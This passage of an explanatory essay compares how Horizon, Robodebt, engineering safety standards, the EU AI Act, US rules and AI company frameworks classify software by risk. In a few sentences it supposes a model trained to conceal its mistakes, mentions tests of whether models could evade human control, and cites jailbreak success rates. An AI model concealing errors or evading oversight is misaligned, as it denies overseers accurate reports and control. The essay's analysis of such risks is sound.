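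English law made those figures hard to challenge. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, prosecutors who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer was working properly. Parliament abolished that requirement in 1999, the year the Horizon installation began. The UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) describes the rule that followed, a presumption that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. For a word processor or an office clock, this presumption saves time and rarely does harm. But postmasters needed evidence to the contrary and were poorly placed to get it, because each saw only one branch's part of Horizon, Fujitsu held the records of known faults, and the Post Office denied that there was a problem.

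Innocent people could have good reason to plead guilty, and their pleas made Horizon's figures look more reliable to outsiders than they were. The inquiry thinks it very likely that many defendants were charged with both theft and false accounting. Their lawyers would have told them that a theft conviction probably meant prison, but that they might avoid it by admitting false accounting.

Overall reliability was also the wrong thing to measure. The Post Office's expert witness, Robert Worden, started from the design of the whole system and used statistics to argue that bugs had not caused the claimants' losses. The claimants' expert, Jason Coyne, started from Fujitsu's records of incidents and known errors. He and his team examined about 7,500 of them, nearly ten times as many as Worden. The judge preferred Coyne's evidence and found that Worden's statistical exercise rested on invalid or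 flawed assumptions and proved nothing.

Even a sound estimate of Horizon's overall reliability could have misled a court. To use invented figures, suppose that out of a million monthly branch accounts, Horizon creates a large false shortfall in 100 and thieves cause a real one in another 100. Horizon is correct for 99.99 per cent of accounts, yet if the Post Office prosecutes everyone with a large shortfall, half of the defendants are innocent. A court therefore needs to know how often a reported shortfall is false.

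The government asked for evidence on the presumption in January 2025, after BCS (2025), the professional body for computing in Britain, and others had called for a review. Going back to the old rule might not be enough. Probable Futures, a research project at Northumbria University, argues in its submission that both section 69 and the presumption are outdated, because courts now deal with much more than stored records. Police and prosecutors are starting to use AI systems whose outputs are probabilities, and a certificate that such a system was working normally would not show that a particular output was true.

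### Ruin and suicide

The inquiry published the first volume of its report in July 2025. Families attributed 13 suicides to the false shortfalls, six of them by former postmasters. Williams could not definitively find that Horizon had caused these deaths, partly because he had not seen the medical evidence, but he regarded it as "a real possibility". At least 59 people told the inquiry that they had contemplated suicide because of their experiences with Horizon or the Post Office, and ten of them had attempted it. This testimony is good evidence of how severe the harm could be, but not of the average harm, because it was not tested by cross-examination and people who give evidence to an inquiry are more likely than others to have suffered badly.

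Financial ruin often followed a conviction. The Post Office went back to court to confiscate defendants' assets or recover the supposed losses, and some who could not pay were declared bankrupt. Thousands of postmasters who were never prosecuted lost their contracts or paid for losses that did not exist. Neighbours abused some of them as thieves. Over 14,000 claimants had received about £1.73 billion by the end of September 2026, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*. The Justice Gap's *1,500 Post Office victims await compensation from ‘re-traumatising’ redress system* (2026) reports that 611 convictions had been quashed under a 2024 Act.

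The first volume also finds that some Fujitsu employees knew before installation began that Horizon could show false losses, and that a number of Post Office staff knew or should have known. The evidence for this will appear in later volumes. Williams (2026) wrote in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* that the other five volumes were still some months from publication, and they had not appeared by late November. Police were then concentrating on 15 suspects, Rowe reported in *Police 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal probe*.

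Horizon was accounting software and had no safety level. A conventional hazard analysis would probably not have examined it further, because IEC 61508 and related standards cover physical harm, which accounting errors do not directly cause. A broader analysis could have found the danger in 1999. Postmasters' contracts made them pay for shortfalls, and the Post Office brought its own prosecutions, so a false shortfall could lead in a few foreseeable steps to the prosecution of an innocent person. An analyst might not have predicted suicides, but imprisonment alone is serious enough to count as harm.

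The precautions would have been simple. The Post Office could have checked the audit records before acting on any disputed shortfall, and Fujitsu could have told every branch about known faults. Prosecutors and judges could have asked for the error records. Many people inside and outside the two companies could therefore have acted, and postmasters had complained almost from the start.

### Robodebt

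Australia's Robodebt scheme did similar harm, though its software had no comparable fault. From 2015 to 2019, the government used it to look for people who had been overpaid welfare. The software took a person's yearly income from tax records and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year and nothing in the second appeared to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight. Any benefits that person had properly claimed while out of work then looked like an overpayment, and the government demanded the money back. A federal judge later found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people.

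This software, too, was treated as ordinary administration. Testing against the specification would not have revealed the error, because the specification called for averaging. A hazard analysis that tried the method on one person with irregular earnings would have revealed it quickly. Even without that analysis, ministers and senior officials could have stopped the scheme before it began. A royal commission reported in 2023 that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that the method was not lawful without new legislation.

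### Whether a higher class would have helped

Many people would describe all these cases as failures of planning, management or law. On this view, hospitals should be able to work without computers, companies should tell the truth about their products, and prosecutors should have to prove their case. They would say that ordinary software is good enough when these conditions are met, and that a higher criticality level will not protect people when they are not.

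Much evidence supports this. The Chicago pharmacy kept working because it had paper, and Robodebt went ahead despite legal advice. A safety-critical role does not guarantee good management either. The National Research Council reports that the FAA knew about the bug in the air traffic control system near Los Angeles before the system failed in 2004. The FAA was distributing a correction and had ordered staff to restart the system every 30 days in the meantime, but they did not. AECL kept insisting that the Therac-25 could not have overdosed anyone. Some Fujitsu staff already knew that the Horizon software could be wrong, so the company did not need better methods to discover this.

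The argument is weaker for CrowdStrike. Poor contingency planning explains why some organisations were down for days, but 8.5 million machines crashed because of a missing check, incomplete tests and a release to everyone at once. A higher class would probably have forced the company to deal with at least the first two, but it might also have slowed every later update and left customers open to attack. CrowdStrike added all the main precautions within weeks, so a narrower duty to test and stage its updates could have achieved most of the benefit without the rest of a safety standard.

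Assigning Horizon a safety class might have mattered less for its code than for its oversight, because safety regulation gives someone outside the company the power to demand records and order corrections. The first known Therac-25 overdose was in June 1985, and the machines were recalled in 1987 after American and Canadian regulators intervened. Soon after Horizon was introduced, postmasters began reporting that its figures were false, but no regulator had comparable powers over it. About 555 postmasters had to sue the Post Office together, and the court did not rule on the software until December 2019.

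The comparison is not entirely fair, because a radiation burn is hard to explain away, while missing money can easily be blamed on theft instead of software. An outside investigator might have believed that too. But an investigator with access to Fujitsu's error records would have had the evidence that postmasters lacked, and it is difficult to see how the Post Office could then have denied the faults for two decades.

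Putting all accounting software under such a regime would be very expensive, and most accounting software never leads to anyone's imprisonment. Horizon became dangerous because the Post Office used its figures as proof of crime. A level assigned to that use could have required an independent check of the audit records before each prosecution, while leaving the software used to sell stamps under ordinary commercial standards.

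## Why general-purpose AI is hard to classify

A general-purpose AI model has no single intended use. A company trains one model, and many others build applications on it, from homework helpers to hospital software. Engineers assign a criticality level based on the harm a system could do in a known setting. But the developer of a general-purpose model does not know most of the settings where it will be used, and nobody can yet explain in detail how the model arrives at its answers.

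### Where the eight steps break down

Bloomfield and Rushby divide the engineering of a critical system into eight steps. The table follows an aircraft's autopilot through them and compares it with a general-purpose model:

| Step | Autopilot | General-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Environment | Engineers describe the aeroplane, the weather, the sensors and the crew | It could be a kitchen, a law office or a hospital ward |
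| 2. System requirements | The autopilot must, for example, hold a set altitude | There is no fixed task |
| 3. Hazard analysis | Engineers look for events such as an uncommanded dive | The hazards depend on uses nobody has chosen yet |
| 4. Safety requirements | Engineers set constraints and acceptable failure rates | Without hazards, there is nothing to set them for |
| 5. Requirements validation | Engineers check that the constraints deal with every hazard | There is no complete list to check against |
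| 6. System specification | Engineers describe how the autopilot will work | Training produces the behaviour, not a written design |
| 7. Implementation and verification | Engineers show that the code meets its specification | Tests can only sample the behaviour |
| 8. Assurance case | Engineers argue that all this is enough | The argument has gaps wherever the earlier steps do |

Bloomfield and Rushby attribute the problems in steps 1 to 5 to the model's generality and those in steps 6 and 7 to machine learning. A camera system that only detects pedestrians has just the machine-learning problems. Its makers know it will be in a car and can list the hazards, but they cannot write down how the trained system recognises a pedestrian. The safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf explains in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023) that this is because engineers design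 how a model learns but not what it learns.

Suppliers sometimes have to develop a part before they know where it will go. ISO 26262 lets them assume a use and leave the car maker to check the assumptions later. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, describe how difficult this can be even for an electric motor. A car might have a motor on each wheel or a single motor on the rear axle, and covering every arrangement is more complex than analysing one actual design. A language model has far more possible uses than a motor.

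Another approach is to plan for the worst case, as nuclear engineers do when designing a reactor to survive the largest credible tsunami. Bloomfield and Rushby think the Seoul commitments took this approach by focusing on catastrophic misuse, but they object that nobody explained how the signatories chose those cases. They would rather see companies take some representative applications, including everyday ones, through all eight steps.

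### One model in three uses

Suppose three organisations use exactly the same model. A supermarket's app suggests recipes, a health service's chatbot advises patients about their symptoms, and a hospital's agent, a program that can take actions as well as write text, updates patients' records. The US military standard's criticality index, on which 1 is the most demanding grade, would separate them:

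| Use | A harmful error | Who could catch it | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipes | A dish gives someone a mild stomach upset | The cook, who need not follow the suggestion | 4 |
| Advice to a patient | The chatbot mistakes a heart attack for indigestion, and the patient dies | The patient, who can still ask a doctor | 3 |
| Changing hospital records | The agent deletes a penicillin allergy, and a nurse gives a fatal dose | Nobody, if changes take effect without review | 1 |

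These grades are only illustrative, since the US military wrote the standard for its own equipment, but the model is the same in all three rows. McDermid and colleagues make the same point about a humanoid robot. In a care home, it needs limits on how hard it can press against a frail person. In a factory, the main precaution may be a way for maintenance staff to switch off its autonomy before they approach it.

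The grades also depend on details the model's developer cannot see. The recipe app would rise to 3 if people asked it how to preserve food at home, because badly preserved food can cause fatal botulism. The patient chatbot would rise to 1 if patients had to act on its advice immediately. The hospital might bring its agent down to 2 by requiring a pharmacist to confirm each change and adding several independent safeguards.

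A general chatbot is harder to classify than any of these because one person may use it for several purposes in an afternoon. Someone who asks for a recipe may then describe chest pain, which changes the appropriate criticality level mid-conversation.

### When people rely on a tool beyond its purpose

A harmless use may become dangerous later. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, draws on work by Leveson and Rasmussen on how systems drift towards higher risk. Users depart from the designers' procedures, often for sensible reasons, such as a lack of time or a better method they have learned from experience. Organisations under pressure to cut costs let their safeguards weaken. Rasmussen found this drift predictable, so managers can watch for it.

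In May 2016, Joshua Brown died in Florida when his Tesla, using its Autopilot driver-assistance feature, hit a lorry crossing the road. Tesla stressed that drivers had to stay engaged and keep their hands on the wheel. According to Dobbe, American accident investigators found that the car's design let drivers disengage for long periods and use the feature against the company's guidance.

Bloomfield and Rushby point out that many critical systems have trained operators, whereas members of the public use AI without training and may use it for purposes its makers did not anticipate.

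Companies also come to depend on software in ways its developers didn't intend. Shaw repeats a story from Lewis Binns, who works on software for measuring silicon wafers. Binns's component collected data for its own use, and when he changed what it collected, other users complained because they depended on data he had never meant to share. Shaw adds that even correcting a bug can cause new errors if users have compensated for it. A hospital could have the same trouble if its staff learned to correct for one version of a model and the developer then replaced it.

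A chart in Shaw's 2026 keynote, which she first published in 2021, plots applications by the consequence of a failure and the degree of automation, meaning how unlikely it is that a person would notice a developing problem and step in. "Good enough" software will do where the consequences are mild and someone is paying attention, but developers should aim for correctness where the consequences are grave and nobody is watching. Shaw places each application by how people usually use it, so its position can change as they come to rely on it.

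The hospital's agent might at first only draft changes for a clerk to approve. If the clerk starts approving drafts without reading them after months without a mistake, the agent has moved along the automation axis, even though nobody has changed the software or the official procedure. If doctors then stop asking patients about allergies because the records have always been right, the agent moves along the consequence axis too. Since nobody decided to make it safety-critical, there was no obvious occasion to reassess it.

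The chart has no axis for the number of users, so an app with a thousand users would have the same position as one with a hundred million if they did the same job.

### AI-written code in critical products

A general-purpose model can also write software, and the consequences of its mistakes depend on where the code is used. According to *Culture Clashes* (2026), language models have improved so rapidly that it is attractive to use them for almost every task in engineering safety-critical systems, though the results may fall short of the quality those systems need.

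In *Generation and Verification* (2026), Zinovyeva, Taleb and colleagues tried a coding assistant on live projects at AUMOVIO, a car-parts supplier. The assistant could write a function, edit one or check code against a set of rules. In a two-week pilot, nine developers reported using the checking tool most, including on code they had written themselves. Zinovyeva and colleagues think the model that wrote a piece of code is poorly placed to judge whether it needs scrutiny, so they let developers run the check directly.

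Zinovyeva and colleagues used automatic checks that only look for patterns in the text of the code, so the checks can miss faults in what the code does. On 574 C functions, generated code scored better than the engineers' production code. The researchers attribute this to how the checks score code and do not claim that the generated code was better.

Aviation already has rules for tools that write or check code. Under DO-330, a companion to DO-178C, developers must qualify a tool if they intend to rely on its output without full manual verification, as *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025) explains. Qualifying a tool means showing that it is dependable enough for its job. LDRA's *DO 330 Test Tool Qualification Technical Briefing*, from a company that sells testing tools, gives the tool qualification levels (TQLs), of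 which TQL-1 is the strictest:

| What the tool could do | Level A software | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert an error | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Miss an error, when developers skip other work because of the tool | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Only miss an error | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

A language model that wrote level A code without full checking of its output would need to be qualified to TQL-1. That is roughly as demanding as level A itself, and nobody knows how to produce the evidence for a learned model. Updates would also be a problem, because AI companies may replace a model several times while an aircraft is in development. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) explains that developers can reuse a qualified tool without further work only if its version, requirements and operating environment stay the same. After a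 change, they have to work out which parts of the qualification still hold and renew the rest.

Pothon states in *Dissimilar tools* that developers don't need to qualify a tool if they verify everything it produces to the usual standard. AI-written code can therefore be used in an airliner on the same terms as code from a newly hired programmer. This rule is sensible because it applies the scrutiny to the code that will fly, but it works only if the checks are independent of the model that wrote the code.

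Tests can miss a misread requirement if they are based on the same misreading as the code. Leveson described an accident forty years ago, retold by Shaw, that shows this. The requirements for a computer controlling a chemical reactor included an instruction to leave all "controlled variables" as they were if a fault occurred. The engineers meant the temperature and pressure, but the programmers thought it meant settings such as the position of a valve. A fault occurred just after the computer had opened the valve that added catalyst, so the computer left the valve open and the reactor overheated. A test based on the programmers' reading would have passed. If developers use one model to write both the code and the tests, it can make the same mistake in both.

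*An AI-Based Toolchain Vision for Developing Safety Critical and Compliant Systems* (Slotosch, 2025) proposes that AI tools design, write, test and review car software, with conventional tools checking the results and people rarely intervening. The proposal is mainly theoretical. Conventional checks such as static analysis would catch many coding errors, but probably not the reactor error, because the code correctly implemented the wrong reading.

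### Setting a tolerable risk

Engineers who know what an application is for must still decide how much risk is tolerable, and Khlaaf argues that they cannot yet do this properly for AI. Models are so large, and their outputs so variable, that they fail in new ways, and nobody can quantify those failures as engineers do for control systems. Many methods for gaining confidence in ordinary software, including mathematical proof, have no established equivalent for learned models.

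Researchers had made only partial progress by 2026. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, drew on a workshop with 22 experts and found no consensus on the state of the art. The methods used in nuclear power assume that engineers can list in advance most of the ways a system might fail. This is a poor assumption for a general-purpose model because people can ask it anything. One proposed replacement is a Bayesian network, which links the probabilities of the steps leading to a disaster and revises them as evidence arrives. Experts still have to supply many of those probabilities, and well-calibrated estimates are difficult to get.

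Even if the risk were measured, someone would still have to decide whether it was tolerable. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Khlaaf and West argue that the public and its representatives should decide. They cite the nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr, who proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of one death a year per 10,000 people, the same as HSE's limit for members of the public. Starr thought that in a democracy technologists should measure the risk and leave the decision to others. Khlaaf and West object that AI companies now both measure the risk and decide what is tolerable.

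The missing failure rates may matter less than Khlaaf suggests. DO-178C and the military index do not use them to grade ordinary software, and the recipe app, the chatbot and the agent were also graded without them. The difficulty comes after grading, because a high grade requires evidence that nobody can produce for a learned model, such as links from each requirement to the code that implements it.

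Khlaaf proposes defining where each system should work. Makers of self-driving cars already specify an operational design domain, such as motorways in clear weather. She would have developers of other AI systems specify the application, the people involved, the parts of the system where harm could arise, the groups it might treat unfairly and the assets at stake. They would then assess the risks of each intended use separately. One of her examples is a skin-cancer detector that may miss cancers on darker skin because its training data did not properly represent those patients.

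Unlike most of the older scales, her severity scale also takes some account of how many people an error affects. A consequential error that affects many ranks above one that affects a few.

Error rates are easier to measure in a fixed domain. Suppose the hospital restricts its agent to one kind of record, and staff check 3,000 randomly chosen changes without finding a serious error. By the 3/r rule, they can be 95 per cent confident that the rate of serious errors is below 1 in 1,000, as long as the model and the mix of changes stay the same. Nobody could run a comparable test for all of a model's possible uses, because there is no fixed mix of tasks to sample.

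Khlaaf leaves open how to estimate the likelihood of most hazards. A domain is also harder to enforce for a chatbot than for a car. A car can use its map to block self-driving in a city, but a recipe chatbot has to infer from the wording that someone is asking about medicine, and it can get that wrong.

### Whether to grade the model or its use

Bloomfield and Rushby would judge each application, not just the model. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), they urge developers and regulators to pursue "safe use of AI" instead of "safe AI". A hospital can work out what would happen if its records were wrong, decide how dependable the system has to be and surround the model with guards, all without understanding how the model works. Making the model itself trustworthy would mean training away a huge number of individually rare defects, and Bloomfield and Rushby expect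 that some will always remain.

Bloomfield and Rushby's argument works best where AI does a small job, such as recognising objects for a self-driving car, within a system that has plenty of conventional engineering. It is less convincing when the application is little more than a language model with a set of instructions. They acknowledge that it is then hard to specify a correct answer or check for one. They also concede that harm can come from a model's capabilities rather than from a failure. For example, a model might follow a user's request for help making a biological weapon.

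People who want to grade the model itself start from its capabilities. McDermid and colleagues call this work "upstream" safety because it examines a model before anyone has chosen an application. They call the traditional assessment of a system in its setting "downstream" safety. Upstream researchers test whether a model could help with weapons or cyberattacks, or evade human control, and AI companies use such tests to sort their models into capability tiers.

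A dangerous capability can be available through every application that uses the model. Suppose 10,000 applications share one model, and each independently has a 99.9 per cent chance of stopping a determined attacker. The chance that they all stop the attacker is 0.999^10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. An ordinary fault in one application mainly harms that application's users, but an attacker who wants a weapon can search for an application that fails to stop them and then use the weapon on anybody.

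Application developers can do even less if the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, are public. Anyone can then run the model without an application's safeguards and retrain it to remove the safeguards built into it. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) therefore advises regulators to leave a margin of safety and to set some limits as if the model had no guardrails.

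The same reasoning applies to a model's tendencies. If training left a model inclined to conceal its mistakes, the recipe app, the patient chatbot and the hospital agent would all inherit the problem. Each developer would see only a small part of it, and none could correct it in the model itself.

Khlaaf and West argue that safety always depends on context, so a general test of capabilities cannot show that a model is safe for a particular job. For example, a model that could never help anyone build a weapon might still delete an allergy from a patient's record. Khlaaf and West also criticise companies for promising to avoid "catastrophe" without defining it. They worry most that military buyers will mistake such promises for the kind of safety case they are used to.

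Upstream results can be hard to interpret because whether a model's failure rate is acceptable depends on what people will use it for, which the upstream frameworks mostly leave out. McDermid and colleagues note that attempts to get round a model's safeguards have succeeded tens of per cent of the time in some tests, while targets in traditional safety engineering may allow no more than one unsafe failure in a million hours.

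In October 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby also thought that threats from far more capable AI were remote. Models have advanced quickly since then, which weakens that part of their case, but their argument for judging a hospital's system in the hospital does not depend on it.

A general-purpose model and each application built on it need separate grades. If only the model were graded, a recipe app and a hospital system that use it would have to meet the same standard, which would be too strict for the app or too lax for the hospital. If only the applications were graded, nobody would be responsible for a capability that thousands of them share.

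McDermid and colleagues want to connect the two kinds of assessment. They compare a dangerous capability to an aircraft engine that bursts and cuts power, hydraulic and fuel lines together, which engineers treat as a special category of risk because its effects spread so far. They propose a safety case with two linked arguments, one about the general-purpose model and one about the system that uses it. The model's developer would describe the general ways the model goes wrong, and each application's developer would work out what those could mean for their application. For example, AI often does worse in conditions unlike its training data, so a car maker would ask whether a system trained on French roads could misread German signs.

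Regulators could divide the work in a similar way. A maritime authority would judge AI that plans ships' voyages, while a national AI regulator would deal with direct misuse and failures across sectors, such as the booking systems for every kind of transport failing at once. This arrangement would depend on model developers sharing test results and announcing changes in advance. Otherwise, a hospital might discover an update only when its agent starts making new mistakes, and could not keep its own assessment current.

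## How laws and AI companies sort AI by risk

The European Union's AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose and general-purpose models according to their capabilities, as European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) explains. Other laws can impose stricter duties based on how many people use a service, or on what would stop working without it. A popular chatbot may therefore be in the top class under one of these tests and in no class under another.

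### What the system is for

The European Commission's *AI Act*, an online overview of the law, describes four levels of risk. The law bans a few practices, such as social scoring. It sets detailed requirements for high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications or AI in surgical robots. For a third group, the main requirement is to disclose that AI is being used. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Transparency*, chatbot providers have had to tell people that they are talking to an AI system since 2 August 2026, unless this is obvious. The law places almost no requirements on the remaining systems.

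The European Commission's *Article 6* gives two ways for a system to become high-risk under the EU AI Act. The first covers AI that is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, if the product needs an independent assessment before sale. The regulated products include lifts, toys and medical devices. The second covers sensitive uses listed in Annex III, including recruitment, credit scoring, exam marking and policing. That list goes well beyond safety in the engineers' sense, because the Act also protects fundamental rights.

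The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 and narrowed the definition of a safety component. AI that only adds convenience or efficiency does not count unless its failure would endanger health or safety, which is much the same test an engineer applies in a hazard analysis. For example, AI that shortens waiting times for a lift is a safety component if a fault could move the lift while its doors are open, but not if the worst a fault could do is send people to the wrong floor.

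Article 6 exempts Annex III systems that pose no significant risk and do only a minor task, such as polishing work that a person has finished or preparing material for someone else's assessment. The law firm Freshfields gives the example of turning unstructured data into structured data. A recruitment tool that copies details from CVs into a standard form could be exempt, but not one that scores applicants, because the Act always treats profiling people in the areas Annex III covers as high-risk. But minor tasks can have serious results. If the copying tool regularly dropped one kind of qualification, applicants with that qualification would lose out at every firm that used it.

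Classification depends on a system's intended purpose, which is the use specified by its provider (the company that puts it on the market). This test is hard to apply to a general chatbot. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would treat a general-purpose system as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. An exclusion in the terms of service would not be enough if the advertising promoted those uses. Even the final guidelines will not bind the courts.

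Engineering standards have several levels, but the AI Act has a single high-risk class. According to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the amended text, providers of high-risk systems must manage risks throughout the system's life, test it against thresholds chosen in advance, keep automatic logs and design it so that people can oversee it. They must also reduce the remaining risk until it is "judged to be acceptable". The Act gives no figure comparable to aviation's one in a billion, so providers largely make that judgement themselves. Where appropriate, overseers must also be able to stop the system in a safe state. This requirement suits a surgical robot better than a service like ambulance dispatch, which has no safe state.

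Technical standards are supposed to supply the missing detail. The Commission asked for them in May 2023, but the European standards bodies missed two deadlines. European Parliament Research reports that they had published one standard, on quality management, by October 2026. The delay is one reason the EU postponed the high-risk rules, which were due to apply from August 2026. They will now apply to Annex III uses from 2 December 2027 and to regulated products from 2 August 2028. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that these dates are fixed, whether or not the standards are ready.

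A system already on the market when the rules start to apply is exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Two firms could therefore sell equivalent recruitment tools in 2028, and only the tool launched after the rules started to apply would have to meet them.

### High-impact AI in the US government

American federal agencies have separate rules for the AI they use themselves. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum from the White House budget office, defines AI as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions that significantly affect matters such as health, safety, civil rights or access to government services. The memorandum presumes that a long list of uses are high-impact, including safety-critical functions of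 infrastructure, patient diagnosis and decisions about benefits.

An agency can rebut the presumption in writing. Otherwise it must test the AI before using it, assess its impact, monitor it and offer human review to people affected by the AI's decisions. Small pilots are exempt, and the agency's chief AI officer can waive individual requirements, but the agency must publish a summary of each waiver. If the agency cannot meet a requirement and has no waiver, it must stop using the AI. The memorandum that this one replaced, OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, had separate categories for AI that affects safety, such as a diagnostic tool, and AI that affects rights, such as a system that decides loans. The current memorandum puts both in the same class.

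Human oversight has less effect on the grade in these schemes than in the engineering standards, which often lower a grade when someone can step in. Arthur Cox, a law firm, notes that human involvement does not remove high-risk status under the Commission's draft guidelines, and under the American memorandum AI can be high-impact with or without human oversight. This seems wise, because a clerk can easily start approving an agent's drafts without reading them. Both schemes still leave some room for argument, since AI that only contributes to a decision may not be its "principal basis".

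Both schemes also cover only AI. The memorandum excludes systems that only follow rules written by people, and the Commission's draft says that not every automated decision-making system qualifies. Horizon's accounting and Robodebt's averaging would therefore probably fall outside both, even though the American list of high-impact uses includes fraud detection and decisions about benefits.

### Medical software

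Medical-device law applies to ordinary software as well as AI. In the EU, software that provides information for diagnosis or treatment is usually in class IIa. It moves up to class IIb if the resulting decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health, and to class III if they could cause death. All three classes require an independent assessment, so AI software in these classes is normally also high-risk under the AI Act. The US Food and Drug Administration also regulates software intended for diagnosis or treatment, but Congress has excluded wellness apps and some tools that help doctors make decisions.

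The maker's stated purpose matters in both systems. When OpenAI was launching a health feature in January 2026, it said that the feature was not intended for diagnosis or treatment. It also reported that more than 230 million people a week asked ChatGPT about health and wellness. If one in a million of them were seriously harmed by following a wrong answer, a product that its maker does not sell as a medical device would be seriously harming about 230 people a week.

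The hospital agent that deleted a penicillin allergy might also fall outside the AI Act's high-risk category, even though it got the strictest grade on the military index. European guidance generally does not treat software that only stores and transfers records as a medical device, and keeping hospital records is not one of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III.

### What the model can do

A developer can estimate the computing power used to train a model before anyone has built an application on it. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single calculations such as a multiplication. A common estimate for a language model is

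training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where the parameters are the model's learned numbers and the tokens are the fragments of text it learned from. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the threshold. With 17 trillion tokens it would take 1.02 × 10^25, and its developer would have to evaluate it for systemic risks, reduce them, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

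The threshold is fairly easy to apply but only loosely related to danger. Better training methods produce more capable models with the same computing power, and a small model can learn from a larger one's answers. The European Commission can therefore designate a model below the threshold. The criteria in Annex XIII to the AI Act include benchmark results, autonomy and access to tools. The Commission says autonomy or tool use can be decisive for the models behind AI agents.

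AI companies test for specific abilities. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels" at which a model could contribute to severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. These levels cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and the automation of AI research. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels, High and Critical. In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, which can carry out tasks on a computer, as High for biology and chemistry.

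The safety levels in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy are based on those used in biology laboratories. In May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 under its third level, with tighter security and filters to block help with weapons. Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model was dangerous enough to need these protections, though it had not established that it was.

All these tiers concern extreme harm, much of it from people who misuse a model, and they are poorly suited to ordinary mistakes.

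Some American states take a similar approach. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and places most of its duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish how they assess catastrophic risk, which the law defines as the risk that a single incident of certain kinds will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The risk from the imaginary chatbot that killed 36,500 people a year, one at a time, would not meet that definition. New York has passed a similar law. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill in Congress that would cover systems above the same training threshold.

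### How many people use it

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, the European Commission can designate an online platform or search engine as "very large" if it has at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated a chatbot for the first time (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). According to Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA*, the Commission reasoned that ChatGPT is a "hybrid service" that counts as a search engine because it can search the web.

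OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply. It must assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks to minors and to users' physical and mental well-being. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU* adds that an outside auditor must check the service every year, that approved researchers can access data, and that fines can reach 6 per cent of global annual revenue.

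The Digital Services Act is the only one of these schemes that places a service in a stricter class based directly on its number of users, so it comes closest to dealing with small risks that add up. But it doesn't account for how much each person uses the service, so a teenager who talks to a chatbot for three hours at a stretch counts the same as someone who asks it one question a month.

It is also unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. OpenAI reported 159.1 million monthly users in the EU for ChatGPT's search function. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, say that the new duties apply to that function, which only some ChatGPT users use. Someone who confides in the chatbot may never trigger a web search. The Commission can investigate the systems behind the service, so it may take a broader view in practice. Mondaq's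 *When A Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine* expects providers of other assistants with web search to watch the case closely. A companion chatbot that never searched the web would probably not count as a search engine, however many people used it.

The AI Act gives reach less weight. Under Annex XIII, the criteria for designating a model as having systemic risk include its number of registered end-users and whether its reach gives it a high impact on the EU market. That impact is presumed once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model. This threshold is low, but a model that meets it is not automatically designated, because the European Commission must weigh all the criteria together (*Recital 111*).

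The 2026 amendments also made the Commission responsible for enforcing the AI Act on AI systems that are, or are part of, very large platforms and search engines. The European Parliament and Council gave the services' reach and potential to cause large societal harms as the reasons. Wide use therefore changes who supervises a chatbot under the AI Act but does not make it high-risk.

### What depends on it

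Other rules cover software whose failure would spread. In 2021 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defined "critical software" for federal agencies. Software qualifies if it, or a component it directly depends on, can do certain things, such as run with elevated privileges or control access to data. Neither the number of users nor the purpose of the computer it runs on affects whether it qualifies.

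NIST's list of critical software categories includes operating systems, web browsers and endpoint security. CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor is endpoint security, so the type of product behind the 2024 outage had been classified as critical three years earlier. The classification didn't prevent the outage because the measures attached to it mostly concern attackers and would not have made CrowdStrike release its data files in stages.

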